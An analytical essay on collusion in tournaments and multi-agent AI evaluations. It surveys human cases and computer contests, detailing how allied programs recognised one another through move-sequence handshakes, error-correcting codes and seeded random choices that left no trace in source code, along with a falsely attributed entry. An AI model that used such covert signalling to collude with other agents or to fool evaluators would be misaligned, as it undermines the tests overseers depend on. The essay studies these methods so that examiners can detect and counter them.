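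*How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, September 2026) presents a rule that deters every pair at λ = 2, whatever the number of entrants. The best earlier rule achieved λ = 11. It deterred an entrant only if the entrant valued its partner's chance of winning the tournament at no more than a twelfth of its own, while the new rule works up to a third. The new rule gives extra weight to an entrant that has beaten an opponent with no other defeat. Such an entrant could make its opponent unbeaten by throwing their match, and the extra weight gives it more to lose.

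Ding and colleagues also study by what factor a pair can raise its joint chance of winning. On this measure, a random knockout offers no protection, because a pair with no chance of winning can gain one by colluding. Suppose B beats A, A beats C, C beats B and D, and D beats A and B. An entrant must win two matches to win a four-entrant knockout, and A and B can each beat only one opponent, so neither can win. If B throws its match to A, then A wins the title whenever the draw pairs them in the first round.

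Another rule, Randomized Death Match, repeatedly picks two surviving entrants at random and eliminates the one that lost their match, until one is left. Ding and colleagues prove that under this rule a pair can never multiply its joint chance of winning by more than 3/2, the best bound any Condorcet-consistent rule can achieve. The rules compare as follows in the four-entrant example.

| Rule | A and B together, honest | A and B together, fixed | C, honest | C, fixed |
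|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random knockout | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Most wins, ties drawn by lot | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Randomized Death Match | 2/9 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

*Chances of winning the title before and after B throws its match to A.*

C loses least under the two lower rules, but it also starts with less. The death match limits the relative gain partly by giving A and B a fair chance from the start, although each won only one match in three. An examiner who wants scores to reflect ability may not want to accept that trade-off.

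This work on reluctant partners is most useful against deals between rival developers. When one designer enters two programs, λ is 0 and the original bound of 1/3 applies.

### Three cases from human sport

The theory so far assumes a single prize. When several entrants qualify for the next round, two of them can both gain from a fixed result without either sacrificing anything. The best-known example is West Germany's match against Austria at Gijón in the 1982 football World Cup. Two teams from their group of four would advance. *Fixing Match-Fixing* (2018) recounts that West Germany had lost 2–1 to Algeria and beaten Chile 4–1, while Austria had beaten Chile 1–0 and Algeria 2–0. Algeria had already finished its matches, with two wins and a defeat.

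According to *When neither team wants to win* (2018), a West German win by one or two goals would send both European teams through and eliminate Algeria, while any other result would eliminate one of the European teams. West Germany scored after ten minutes, and neither side made many serious attempts to attack in the remaining 80. *How to design a multi-stage tournament when some results are carried over?* (Csató, 2017) reports that FIFA, football's governing body, ruled that the teams had broken no rules. The teams may have agreed on the result beforehand, but tacit coordination would have been enough, because each could see that the 1–0 score suited both.

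Organisers have since had the last two matches in each World Cup group start at the same time, so that teams know less about which result they need. An examiner can do the same by withholding all results until every match is over. Simultaneous last matches are impossible in groups of three, where one team must sit out the last match. FIFA nevertheless planned such groups for the 2026 World Cup. *Increasing competitiveness by imbalanced groups* (2025) cites a study by Guyon, who found that the best precaution was to have the strongest team play the first two matches, but that the risk of collusion in at least one group remained unacceptably high. FIFA later switched to groups of four, and *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments* (2026) says that findings of this kind probably influenced the decision.

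At the 2012 Olympics, officials disqualified four women's doubles badminton teams for trying to lose. The top two teams from each group advanced to a knockout, and their group results determined whom they would meet there. After an upset left one of the strongest teams with a low seed, several teams that had already qualified preferred to lose their last group match and avoid a difficult opponent. The format violated monotonicity, the requirement that an entrant can never improve its chances by losing. Each team acted for its own benefit, so this was not collusion in the sense used here. An examiner who sees a system lose on purpose should therefore check whether the format rewards losing before suspecting collusion. Schneider and colleagues cite a proof by Pauly that the fault lies in the group stage and that no change to the knockout stage can remove it.

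Soviet chess players, by contrast, had reasons to help each other over many years. At the 1952 Interzonal tournament in Saltsjöbaden, a qualifier for the world championship, they took the first five places and drew all ten games among themselves, nine of them in 22 moves or fewer. According to reports from the time that appear alongside the chess history blog post *Calculating Collusion* (2010), four players tied for the last qualifying place, and the Soviet player Averbakh got it on a tie-break. If Kotov, who won the event, had beaten Averbakh instead of drawing with him in 20 moves, a non-Soviet player would have qualified.

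A draw gives the two players one point between them, as a win does, so agreeing to draw gains them rest rather than a higher joint score. A long round robin is exhausting, and WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* (2006) explains that quick draws kept the leading Soviet players fresh for later games.

In *Did the Soviets collude?*, Moul and Nye (2009) tested this explanation on games from international qualifying tournaments and Soviet national championships from 1940 to 1978. The national championships served as a comparison because Soviet players had no foreign opponents there to save their strength for. The results were consistent with deliberate draws among the Soviet players and inconsistent with honest competition. Moul and Nye then simulated the period's five Candidates tournaments, which chose the challenger for the world title. Soviet players won all five, an outcome with a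 simulated probability of 60 per cent with collusion and 25 per cent without it.

If the chance was the same in each tournament, these figures imply that collusion reduced the outsiders' combined chance of winning any given tournament from about 24 per cent to about 10 per cent. The sweep is weak evidence of collusion, since it was only 2.4 times as likely with collusion as without, and the pattern of draws is stronger evidence. The estimate also depends on the model. In the 2006 working paper, the chance of a sweep with collusion was 75 per cent.

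The working paper also estimated that Samuel Reshevsky, an American, had a 27 per cent chance of winning the 1953 Candidates tournament if it was fair and 8 per cent if the Soviet players colluded. *Calculating Collusion* disputes the ratings behind these numbers. Soviet and Western players rarely met, so there were few games for comparing the two groups on one scale. The ratings placed Reshevsky above Vasily Smyslov, who had four wins, nine draws and no losses against him after the war. They also put the Swedish player Ståhlberg level with three leading Soviet players, but he finished last. If the ratings are too high for Western players, they also exaggerate how often one of them should have won, and therefore how much harm collusion did. Leaderboards for AI systems have the same weakness when two groups of entrants seldom play each other.

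Programs do not tire, so a quick draw would save them nothing in most tests. It could help if the rules gave each entrant a fixed amount of computing time for the whole event.

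## Contests won by secretly allied programs

A designer who enters many programs in one contest can sacrifice most of them so that one wins. Programmers did this in a Connect-4 contest in 2002 and in two Prisoner's Dilemma contests in 2004 and 2005. They later published their methods and many of the scores, so readers can work out how much the other entrants lost.

### The 2004 Prisoner's Dilemma contest

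In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose to cooperate or defect without seeing each other's choice. In these contests, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. In the iterated version, the same two programs play many rounds, so each can respond to the other's earlier choices.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this game famous with two computer tournaments, which he described in a 1984 book. A very simple program, tit for tat, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats its opponent's previous move. *The iterated prisoners' dilemma* (2007) describes anniversary reruns of these tournaments, held in July 2004 and April 2005. The organisers changed Axelrod's rules by adding a noisy league, in which a program's chosen move was sometimes reversed, and by inviting researchers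 to enter more than one program.

*New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) reported that the 2004 Prisoner's Dilemma contest had 223 entries, each of which played all the others, and that a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 of them. Southampton's programs took the top three places and many of the lowest. The team may have submitted more than 60, because its own account, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), mentions four teams of 28, or 112 programs. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by rival entrants Slany and Kienreich, also gives a count of 112, though they were not sure that all of these programs worked together.

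### How the handshake worked

The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each Southampton program opened every game with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections, whatever its opponent did. It compared the opponent's opening with two stored sequences, one identifying a team's leader and the other its helpers.

If a helper recognised the leader, it cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected, so the leader got 5 points a round and the helper got none. Two helpers that recognised each other both cooperated. Against any other opponent, a helper defected in every remaining round, while the leader cooperated twice to repair any damage from the handshake and then played tit for tat.

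Giving the leader and the helpers separate sequences protected the team against impostors. A rival might meet many helpers and learn their sequence, but it met the leader only once, so it had little chance to copy the sequence that made helpers give points away. Helpers also checked that a supposed ally kept behaving like one, and defected if it did not.

A longer handshake wastes more rounds, but a short one may match a stranger's opening by accident. With L moves there are 2<sup>L</sup> possible openings, two of which belong to the team, so a program correctly rejects a stranger with an average probability of

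1 − 2/2<sup>L</sup>.

In simulations without noise, Rogers and colleagues found that a handshake of about seven moves worked best. Noise makes long handshakes unreliable, because two allies recognise each other only if both play their whole sequence correctly. If each move goes wrong with probability γ, the chance that both allies play all L moves correctly is (1 − γ)<sup>2L</sup>. With γ = 1/10 and seven moves, this chance is 23 per cent.

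The team solved this problem with error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send messages over unreliable channels. These codes turn each short message into a longer sequence that differs in many places from every other valid sequence. A sequence with a few wrong moves is still closer to the correct one than to any other. The team used a seven-move code in 2004 and a 15-move code in 2005.

| Handshake | Moves | Rejects a stranger | Allies recognise each other |
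|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 75% | 53% |
| Plain | 7 | 98% | 23% |
| Corrects one error | 7 | 88% | 72% |
| Corrects three errors | 15 | 94% | 89% |

*Chances when one move in ten comes out wrong, from the formulas of Rogers and colleagues.*

Once two allies have recognised each other, noise hardly affects them, because neither retaliates against an accidental defection. Noise does much more damage to honest programs, because when two tit-for-tat programs play each other, one accidental defection can start a long series of retaliations.

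### What the helpers cost an honest program

An idealised version of the contest shows what such an alliance does to the scores. Suppose Grossman's 60 programs were one leader and 59 helpers, and each of the other 163 entrants cooperated with any opponent that cooperated and defected against any that defected. Leave out noise and the few rounds used for the handshake. The leader then gets 5 points a move from the 59 helpers and 3 from its other 163 opponents, an average of

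(59 × 5 + 163 × 3) / 222 ≈ 3.53.

An honest cooperator gets only 1 point a move from each helper and 3 from everyone else, including the leader:

(59 × 1 + 163 × 3) / 222 ≈ 2.47.

| | Average without the alliance | Average with the alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 3.00 | 3.53 |
| Honest cooperator | 3.00 | 2.47 |
| Helper | 3.00 | 1.52 |
| All 60 allied programs | 3.00 | 1.55 |

*Points per move in the idealised contest.*

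The leader's advantage over an honest program comes equally from the points helpers give it and the points they deny everyone else. If Southampton had 108 helpers and four leaders, as the team's account implies, the honest cooperator's average would fall further, to 2.03.

The alliance wins only because the organisers rank each program separately. If they ranked entrants by the average score of all their programs, Southampton would come last in this example.

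The leader also doesn't need to play well. Let A be the best honest program's average against independent opponents, B the leader's average against them, m the number of helpers and n the number of opponents. From a result by Slany and Kienreich, the leader finishes first if

m > n(A − B) / (4 + A − B),

where 4 is the difference between the 5 points a helper gives the leader and the 1 point it gives a stranger. With 59 helpers among 222 opponents, a leader that averaged only 1.6 against independent programs would still beat an honest program that averaged 3. A first place is then almost no evidence of skill at the game.

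The real gap in 2004 was smaller, probably because many independent programs did not cooperate steadily. In the league without noise, Southampton's best program scored 117,057 points and the best outsider scored 100,611. With about 200 moves a game, these totals average roughly 2.6 and 2.3 points a move.

The helpers may also have changed the ranking of the programs outside the alliance. The best outsider was Grim, a standard program that cooperates until its opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the game. It finished seven points ahead of OmegaTitForTat, an honest entry by Slany and Kienreich that tries to restore cooperation after a series of defections. They argue that Grim did well because so many opponents were helpers that always defected, and trying to restore cooperation with them wasted points. Slany and Kienreich have an interest in this explanation. They also point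 out that Grim had played 0.92 per cent more rounds. But the mechanism is plausible, and it means an alliance can distort a comparison between two honest systems even when both face the same opponents.

Rogers and colleagues tested a much smaller team in simulated noisy tournaments among 18 well-known strategies. With no team entered, tit for tat came sixth, averaging 2.25 points a move. The researchers then added a team of four helpers and a leader that played tit for tat against strangers. The leader averaged 2.57, while the ordinary tit-for-tat program fell to 2.10 and Gradual, the previous winner, fell from 2.41 to 2.22. The team won 96 per cent of the tournaments, although its leader played no better against strangers than the program that had come sixth.

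### Rival groups and a disguised entry

Slany and Kienreich had entered groups of their own. Their CosaNostra group had a leader, the Godfather, and helpers called Hitmen. Slany had submitted an earlier version to a contest in 1988. The Godfather and a Hitman repeated a short handshake during the game instead of using it only at the start, and the Godfather used two of its moves to signal when the next handshake would come. An impostor that passed the first check would therefore probably fail a later one.

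Another group had an Emperor program and 11,110 individually named clones, of which the organisers admitted one. Slany and Kienreich calculated that 100 additional helpers would have given their Godfather program 43 per cent more points than Southampton's winner. If they were right, the result depended mainly on how many programs the organisers accepted from each entrant.

They built a third group, StealthCollusion, designed to hide its connection with them. They submitted it from a free email account under the name of Constantin Ionescu, an invented Romanian student, and put deliberate typing errors in the message. Its leader could also use the CosaNostra helpers, though imperfectly. The organisers admitted only one copy of its helper program, but they apparently did not notice the deception in 2004 or 2005. In 2005 its leader came fifth in the standard league.

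Slany and Kienreich defend group entries as legitimate. The call for participation had explicitly allowed cooperating strategies, so they thought excluding such entries would have been strange. They add that cartels, secret societies and criminal organisations are part of the social behaviour that the game should help researchers understand. Their argument from the rules is stronger for CosaNostra, which they entered under their own names, than for a group with an invented author.

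They also prove that no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether the two collude, even with access to the source code. They simplify collusion to mean that, after some opening moves, one program defects for a given number of rounds while the other cooperates. The proof constructs a pair that does this only if some other computation eventually stops. An algorithm that could always detect collusion could therefore tell whether any computation stops, which Turing showed is impossible. This matters little in a contest with time limits, where the organiser can run the match and look at the moves.

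Interpreting the moves is a more serious problem. In a 2005 league that allowed only one program per entrant, OmegaTitForTat finished 1.2 per cent behind APavlov. Slany and Kienreich suspected collusion because two programs near the bottom of the table had kept cooperating while APavlov defected against them, apparently in response to a particular opening. But the same two programs had seemed to favour OmegaTitForTat, which had no arrangement with them. Both leading programs try to repair broken cooperation, and their attempts happened to trigger the same response. Slany and Kienreich concluded that their suspicion was most likely mistaken.

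### Reactions and the 2005 rerun

Southampton's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), openly described the entry as a solution that let agents collude instead of competing. Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham, who organised the contest, told Grossman that nothing in the rules excluded the strategy. He said that because teams could submit many programs, it was hard to tell whether the strategy would beat tit for tat in Axelrod's original version. He also thought it would be impossible to prevent entrants from colluding.

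Commentators disagreed about what the result meant. In the discussion under Bertram's blog post *Iterated PD* (2004), the economist John Quiggin objected that Southampton had won only because the contest rewarded the top places, since the average score of its programs was apparently low. Patri Friedman argued that the team had exploited a design flaw. He wrote that soldiers and martyrs use up real resources before they die, whereas adding a program used none of its designer's resources, so the result taught little about human behaviour. Another reader, responding to similar doubts, wrote that life has many contests in which only the top places count. In *Tit-For-Tat Ain't Dead*, Giberson directed readers to an argument that tit for tat had not really lost its title.

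In 2005, the organisers limited each entrant to 20 programs and added the league for single entries, but the limit did not stop the alliances. After the 2004 contest, the Southampton team told Grossman that about 20 programs would have been enough to win, and in 2005 it won the noisy league again, this time with 20. By then, more researchers had adopted the idea. In the league without noise, the CosaNostra Godfather came first, and leaders of different teams took three of the top four places.

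*An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (Au, 2006) measures how much the helpers changed the scores in the noisy league. The league had 165 programs. Four people entered the maximum of 20, and three of them each entered a leader with 19 helpers. Au, the fourth, entered honest programs, including nine versions of the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS). DBS learns how its opponent usually behaves and waits to see whether an unexpected defection recurs before treating it as deliberate. The best version, DBSz, came third, behind two of the leaders.

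DBSz typically scored about 260 points in a 200-move game against a helper and about 530 against a cooperative program. Au recalculated the averages without some of the helpers' games. Removing one more helper from each team raised DBSz's average by about 3.9 points a game and that of BWIN, Southampton's leader, by only 0.33. DBSz overtook the second-placed leader when he had removed three helpers from each team, and BWIN when he had removed nine. If DBSz scored 260 against each of the 57 helpers, leaving them all out would raise its average from 408 to about 485, which means the alliances reduced its score by about a sixth.

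Removing games from the calculation is a fair way to measure this, because the programs carried nothing over from one game to the next. Au also removed 18 of his own entries, and most other programs' scores fell because those entries had cooperated with them. A large number of entries from one designer therefore does not by itself show that they formed a hostile alliance.

| | Leader or best version | Average for the group |
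|---|---|---|
| BWIN and its helpers | 433.8 | 379.9 |
| IMM01 and its helpers | 414.1 | 351.7 |
| DBS, nine versions | 408.0 | at least 390.8 |

*Points per game in the noisy league of 2005.*

*Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (Au and Nau, 2006) points out that both teams averaged less than any version of DBS. Ranking entrants by the average of their programs would have reversed the result, but this remedy is not reliable. In the simulations by Rogers and colleagues, the whole team averaged 2.35 points a move, while the best outsider averaged 2.22. The helpers lost points to their leader but gained more by cooperating with each other, which most of the simulated honest programs could not do reliably when there was noise.

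### A Connect-4 contest

An alliance can also win without lowering the scores of strong outsiders. In *Covert Channels for Collusion in Online Computer Games*, Murdoch and Zieliński describe how they and a colleague won a Cambridge University Computing Society contest for programs that play Connect-4. In this game, two players take turns dropping tokens into the seven columns of an upright board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Each person could enter up to ten programs. The rules banned outside communication but did not explicitly ban collusion.

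In ordinary Connect-4, the player who moves first can force a win. The organisers prevented this by letting players pass, so that nobody could be forced into a bad move. Murdoch and Zieliński found a simple way to guarantee a draw. They divided most of the board into pairs of squares so that every line of four included either both squares of a side-by-side pair or the upper square of a vertical one. Whenever the opponent took one square of a side-by-side pair, their program took the other. In a vertical pair, it never played the lower square, but took the upper one as soon as the opponent played below it. The opponent could therefore never complete a line.

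A program that can guarantee a draw but not a win needs help to finish first. In the league stage, a win was worth two points and a draw one. Murdoch and Zieliński's helpers, called Chickens, drew with independent programs and lost on purpose to the leaders, called Foxes. A Fox would therefore finish one point ahead of equally perfect independent programs for each Chicken. The top five programs advanced to a knockout, so Murdoch and Zieliński added an intermediate class, Roosters, which lost to Foxes and beat Chickens, to fill all five places.

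The allied programs recognised each other by means of a shared secret number. At most points in a game, several moves are equally good. An allied program listed these in column order and used a pseudo-random number generator to choose one. All the allies started their generators from the secret number, so each could predict which move an ally would make. After ten moves there were at least 960 possible sequences, so an unallied program that chose evenly among them would match the expected one at most about once in 960 games. A program that recognised a superior ally passed until it lost. The Foxes needed no recognition code, and an inspector who read the winners' source code would have found no sign of collusion.

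| Programs | League points |
|---|---|
| 2 Foxes | 142 each |
| 4 Roosters | 128–131 |
| 7 stronger independent programs | 88–99 |
| 24 Chickens | 72–75 |
| 6 weaker independent programs | 54–71 |

*League results, from Murdoch and Zieliński and from Murdoch's slides *Collusion in online competitions using covert channels* (2003).*

The allies took the first six places, so no outsider reached the knockout. A strong program scored at least as well against the Chickens as it would against any opponent that guaranteed a draw. The Chickens harmed outsiders only by raising the Foxes and Roosters above them in the ranking. A strong outsider's points therefore still showed how well it played, but its rank did not.

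Weak independent programs had a similar effect by accident. Strong independent programs beat them, while the Foxes, which were designed to draw, usually did not, so each weak entrant helped every strong independent program. Murdoch and Zieliński calculated that, in the worst case, they needed more Chickens than there were weak entrants, and they had 24 Chickens to six weak entrants.

One proposed defence borrows from elections by single transferable vote. The organiser removes the lowest-scoring programs and all the points that others won against them, recalculates the table and repeats the process. When applied to the actual results, this method eliminated every Chicken and removed the unfair advantage. But it didn't find a winner, because the Foxes tied with all the stronger independent programs.

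The method depends on the helpers scoring low. In noisy Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, Rogers and colleagues tested a similar format, which replays the tournament after removing the program with the lowest total so far. A team of three or more won every time, because its helpers usually ranked just below the leader and the format removed honest programs first. A harsher version, which used only scores from the latest round robin, reduced a five-program team's wins from 96 to 55 per cent. Rogers and colleagues attribute much of this reduction to chance, since each elimination depended on a single noisy tournament.

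Murdoch and Zieliński also suggest that an expert could look for programs that are exceptionally unlucky, or whose skill suddenly changes during a game. Designers who expected such checks could disguise their programs' losses.

### Handshakes that nobody designed

Slany and Kienreich predicted that group cooperation would eventually emerge by itself if researchers bred new strategies by artificial evolution. Knight, Harper and colleagues found an example in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017). They studied 164 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma using the Moran process, a model of evolution in which every program in a small population plays all the others. The model then copies one program, chosen with a probability proportional to its score, and the copy replaces a program chosen at random. This repeats until every program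 uses the same strategy.

The researchers trained three new strategies to take over such populations. Each was a finite state machine, a program with a small number of internal states that chooses its next move based on its current state and its opponent's last move. Training repeatedly changed these machines at random and kept the most successful. Each candidate started as half of the population and competed against one of 150 other strategies.

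Two of the three machines developed a handshake, though the researchers had not built one in. The first opens with two cooperations and a defection, then keeps cooperating if its opponent opened the same way. The second plays one cooperation and two defections against a copy of itself and then cooperates, but it defects against almost all other strategies. The third, which trained in a smaller population with a little noise, has no handshake and cooperates with any opponent that cooperates.

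The training goal helps explain this result. A candidate succeeded when its copies took over the population, so it gained by helping copies of itself and harming all others. Strategies trained to maximise their own total score were the best at spreading through populations of other strategies, and they cooperated with many of them. The strategies with handshakes were the best at preventing others from taking over.

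A shared handshake therefore does not prove that a designer planned an alliance, or even that two programs have a common origin. The second machine also cooperates with two existing strategies, Fortress3 and Fortress4, because they use a similar opening. The experiment does not show whether noise prevents handshakes from evolving, since the third machine also had fewer states and trained in a smaller population than the other two.

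## Contests whose rules allowed collusion

An entrant could win the Prisoner's Dilemma and Connect-4 contests with an alliance, although forming one was not the purpose of either contest. Two later competitions made coordination part of the test. In the Lemonade Stand Game, first held in 2009, each team entered one program, which had to find a partner among the other teams' programs. In the collusion track of the Supply Chain Management League, several copies of each team's program ran in the same simulation, so every copy had partners from the start.

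### How the Lemonade Stand Game works

Three players each put a lemonade stand at one of twelve places around an island, laid out like the hours on a clock. They choose at the same time and cannot send messages. Customers go to the nearest stand. After each round the players see where everyone stood and choose again, for 100 rounds.

In *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011), a player with a place to itself scores the sum of the distances to the next stand clockwise and the next stand anticlockwise. If two players share a place, they get 6 each and the third gets 12. If all three share one, each gets 8. The payoffs always total 24, so the game is constant-sum and the average is 8 per player.

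Suppose A stands at 12 o'clock and B at 6. At 3, C scores 3 + 3 = 6, and at 1, it scores 1 + 5 = 6. It also scores 6 if it stands in the same place as A or B. The pair therefore holds C to 6 wherever C stands, and divides the other 18.

C can always secure that much. If A and B are d places apart by the shorter route, a C that picks its place at random averages

6 + (6 − d)²/6

for any d from 1 to 6, and nearly 12 if A and B share a place. The average is never below 6, so 6 is C's guaranteed value.

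A and B can take more from C only if C stays where it is. If C stays at 2 o'clock, A can stand at 1 and B at 3. C then scores 1 + 1 = 2, while A and B score 11 each, because each is 1 place from C and, in the other direction, 10 from its partner. But if C moves to 8 o'clock in the next round and the others stay, C scores 10 and they score 7 each. Zinkevich and his co-authors call this "sandwich" unstable and the opposite placement stable.

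Here A and B can stand still in full view, without the secret coin that the pair needed in the odd-one-out game. If C picks at random, A and B average 9 each, and no player can do better by changing its own play, so the pairing needs no enforcement. All three picking at random is also an equilibrium, with an average of 8 each. The pairing is therefore collusion in the strong sense of Foxabbott and colleagues.

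The difficulty lies in settling on one arrangement without messages. Any of three pairs could form, each in 12 ways, which makes 36 possibilities.

The excluded player, C, cannot change its own score by moving, but its place determines how the other two split their combined score of 18. If A is at 12 and B is at 6, they score 9 each when C is at 3. When C is at 1, A scores 7 and B scores 11, and when C joins A, A scores 6 and B scores 12. C is therefore a kingmaker, like player 2 in three-player Kuhn poker, and can use this power to break up the pair.

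Suppose C alternates between joining A at 12 o'clock and standing at 3 o'clock. A gets 6 points when C joins it and 9 when C stands at 3 o'clock. In the second case, A would also get 9 points by standing opposite C at 9 o'clock, so A can change partners without losing points and escape the 6-point rounds. Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues (2011), in *Using Iterated Reasoning to Predict Opponent Strategies*, describe C's alternation as punishment followed by reward.

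### The first two contests

Nine teams entered each of the first two contests. Zinkevich and colleagues counted how often two players stood opposite each other and how often a player fell below its guaranteed value, and compared both counts with random play.

| | Random play | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players stand opposite each other | 22.9% | 67.6% | 96.7% |
| Some player scores below 6 | 41.7% | 14.8% | 1.6% |

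*Share of rounds.*

Programs by different designers could thus find partners through their moves alone, and they rarely sandwiched anyone. The organisers suggest that a player may lose more than it gains by setting up a sandwich, because it gives up the chance of a lasting partnership. They also found that the ranking in both years stayed the same when they counted only the rounds with an opposite pair. A program's rank therefore depended on how often it belonged to a pair and how much it earned during those rounds.

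The change between the two years may reflect programs becoming better at pairing, but the field also changed. Zinkevich (2011) named Alberta, Arizona and Georgia Tech as newcomers in 2010, and the 2009 figures leave out Brown's program, which took two weeks to play its matches.

### How EA2 chose a partner

EA2, by a team from Southampton and Imperial College London, won the first contest. Sykulski, Chapman and colleagues explain in *EA2* that the program compared each opponent with two ideal types: Stick, which never moves, and Follow, which stands opposite where another player stood in the previous round. Either is easy to work with, because EA2 can stand opposite a Stick player or wait for a Follow player to stand opposite it.

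EA2 measured how closely opponent i resembled a Stick with the index

s<sub>i</sub> = −Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> d(a<sub>i</sub>(k), a<sub>i</sub>(k − 1))<sup>ρ</sup>.

Here a<sub>i</sub>(k) is the opponent's place in round k, d is the distance around the circle, and the weights w<sub>k</sub> add up to 1 and shrink by a quarter for each round further back. The team set ρ to 1/2. A perfect Stick has an index of 0, and a player that moves four places every round has an index of −2. The follow index is calculated the same way, but uses the opponent's distance from the place opposite another player's last position.

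The best role depends on the other two players. If both are Sticks, a Follow averages 9 and a third Stick averages 8. If both are Follows, a Stick gets 12 because they both move to the place opposite it and collide. EA2 used the two indices to choose between the roles, and stayed in one place for its first five moves to avoid looking random.

EA2 also had two ways to interfere with a partnership between its two opponents. If one opponent was following the other as it moved about, EA2 took the place the other had just left, so that the follower ended up opposite EA2. If the opponents already stood opposite each other, EA2 chose the one that behaved more like a follower and tried to draw it away with punishment and reward.

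### What a score in this game measures

Average scores in the final table ranged from 8.62 points a round for EA2 to 6.99 for Kuhlmann, which picked its places at random. If every match had one steady pair that split 18 points a round equally, a program's average would be 6 + 3q, where q is the share of its matches in which it belonged to the pair. An average of 8 would mean the program was in the pair in two-thirds of its matches, and EA2's score would mean about seven-eighths.

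The scores within single line-ups varied much more. Sykulski and colleagues published EA2's results against ten pairs of opponents, five of which appear here.

| Line-up | EA2 | RL3 | Pujara | ACT-R | Schapire | Kuhlmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA2, RL3, Pujara | 6.84 | 7.91 | 9.23 | | | |
| EA2, RL3, ACT-R | 8.64 | 8.60 | | 6.75 | | |
| EA2, Pujara, ACT-R | 8.80 | | 8.84 | 6.36 | | |
| EA2, ACT-R, Schapire | 8.68 | | | 8.79 | 6.54 | |
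| EA2, Schapire, Kuhlmann | 8.75 | | | | 8.74 | 6.51 |

*Average points per round.*

ACT-R, from Carnegie Mellon, scored below 7 when EA2 could pair with RL3 or Pujara instead, and 8.79 when EA2's other possible partner was Schapire. Schapire, from Princeton, scored 6.54 when EA2 could pair with ACT-R instead, and 8.74 when EA2's only other possible partner was the random program. Each of these differences is larger than the gap between first and last place in the contest. A score from a single line-up therefore mostly reflects whether a more attractive partner was present. The contest could still rank the programs because it ran every possible trio.

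Even EA2 was left out once, when RL3, from Rutgers, took the place opposite Pujara first. EA2 spent much of that match trying unsuccessfully to lure RL3 away. Although RL3 belonged to the pair, it scored 7.91, less than an average share, while Pujara scored 9.23, probably because EA2's punishment moved points from RL3 to Pujara. An excluded program can thus affect how its opponents compare with each other.

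Mahesh, Bishop and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Playing Coopetitive Polymatrix Games with Small Manipulation Cost* that a partnership keeps a player ahead of the third player, but its partner may finish ahead of both. A player that wants to finish first therefore has to know when to change sides. In a variant they study, one player can pay to alter what the others earn from their dealings with it. Against opponents that learn which moves earn more, this player can secure the win in the long run at an arbitrarily small cost per round. An examiner who lets systems make side payments in such a game should not assume that small payments are harmless.

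The score in this test combines a program's skill at choosing a partner with how easy the program is to choose as a partner. The random program came last and the program that adapted its role came first, as they should in a valid test. But Pujara's program, which tied for second place, did not choose partners at all. It stayed in one spot and moved only when its score fell too low, and other programs chose it because it was predictable. Zinkevich had found the same thing before the contest, when a program that never moved won a trial tournament against more sophisticated ones. An examiner interested only in skill at choosing partners would have to separate the two.

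Wunder and colleagues observe that the first few rounds settled many matches, and that simple rules therefore beat learning methods that need more data. A program that needed 50 rounds to judge its opponents well would often find them already paired with each other.

### Uneven customers in 2011

The 2011 contest placed one, two or three customers at each spot, with the number chosen at random before each match. Each customer was worth 6 points, so the expected total was 144 points a round, an average of 48 per player. Standing opposite a partner no longer fixed the third player's share, and the choice of place became more important, because one side of the island could be busier than the other.

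Eight programs entered, and Rutgers won with 50.4 points a round, ahead of Harvard with 49.0. Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues (2012) explain in *A Framework for Modeling Population Strategies by Depth of Reasoning* that the winner used a version of their method for predicting how many levels of reasoning its opponents use. A level 0 player chooses at random. A level 1 player chooses the best place against two level 0 players, and a level 2 player chooses the best place against one opponent of each lower level. Most entrants opened at level 1 or below, so a level 2 opening did best.

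The full method finds three places that would suit one player each. Two players will often want the best one, and both lose points until one moves. The program therefore estimates how long its opponents will stay in a contested place. If they usually leave soon, it takes the best place and waits. If they usually stay, it may take a lesser place and leave the other two to compete. After the opening, it compares the points it has lost by staying with what it could gain if an opponent moves.

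Wunder and colleagues estimated each entrant's level of reasoning and patience from its play, then used these estimates to predict the scores. The predictions ranked the eight programs in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. This is weak confirmation, because the estimates and the scores came from the same eight programs.

Their later experiments show how much a program's score depends on which others are entered. When they added the full version of their program to the 2011 entrants, Brown's program averaged 48.4. When they kept only the new program and the top four, Brown's unchanged program fell to an average of 43.1. The other three also lost points, but none lost more than 1.7. A leaderboard from either field alone would have been misleading about how far Brown's program stood behind the others.

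### The rules of 2012

The Lemonade Stand Game's *Draft Rules of the Tournament* (2012) explicitly allowed collusion between programs: "If two bots determine how to collude, that is completely within the rules." Each team could submit one program, and teams were not to discuss the game with each other because that might give them an unfair advantage. The rules therefore allowed programs to coordinate tacitly or form pacts during play, but excluded prearranged handshakes like Southampton's.

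The distinction matters because a prior agreement between two teams could decide a contest. When nine programs play one match in every possible trio, each program plays 28 matches, and any two programs meet in 7 of them. Suppose two teams agreed beforehand where their programs would stand, and that this raised each program's score from 8 to 9 in those 7 matches. Each would gain 0.25 points on its overall average, more than the 0.10 by which EA2 won the first contest. The other seven programs would lose only about 0.07 each, so their teams would probably not notice.

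The same rules gave programs much more time to find partners. Earlier contests had erased each program's memory after every match, but in 2012 a program would keep its memory for about 180,000 rounds, or 1,800 matches. Wunder and colleagues expected opponents to remain anonymous, so a program could return to an old partner only if it recognised that partner's style of play.

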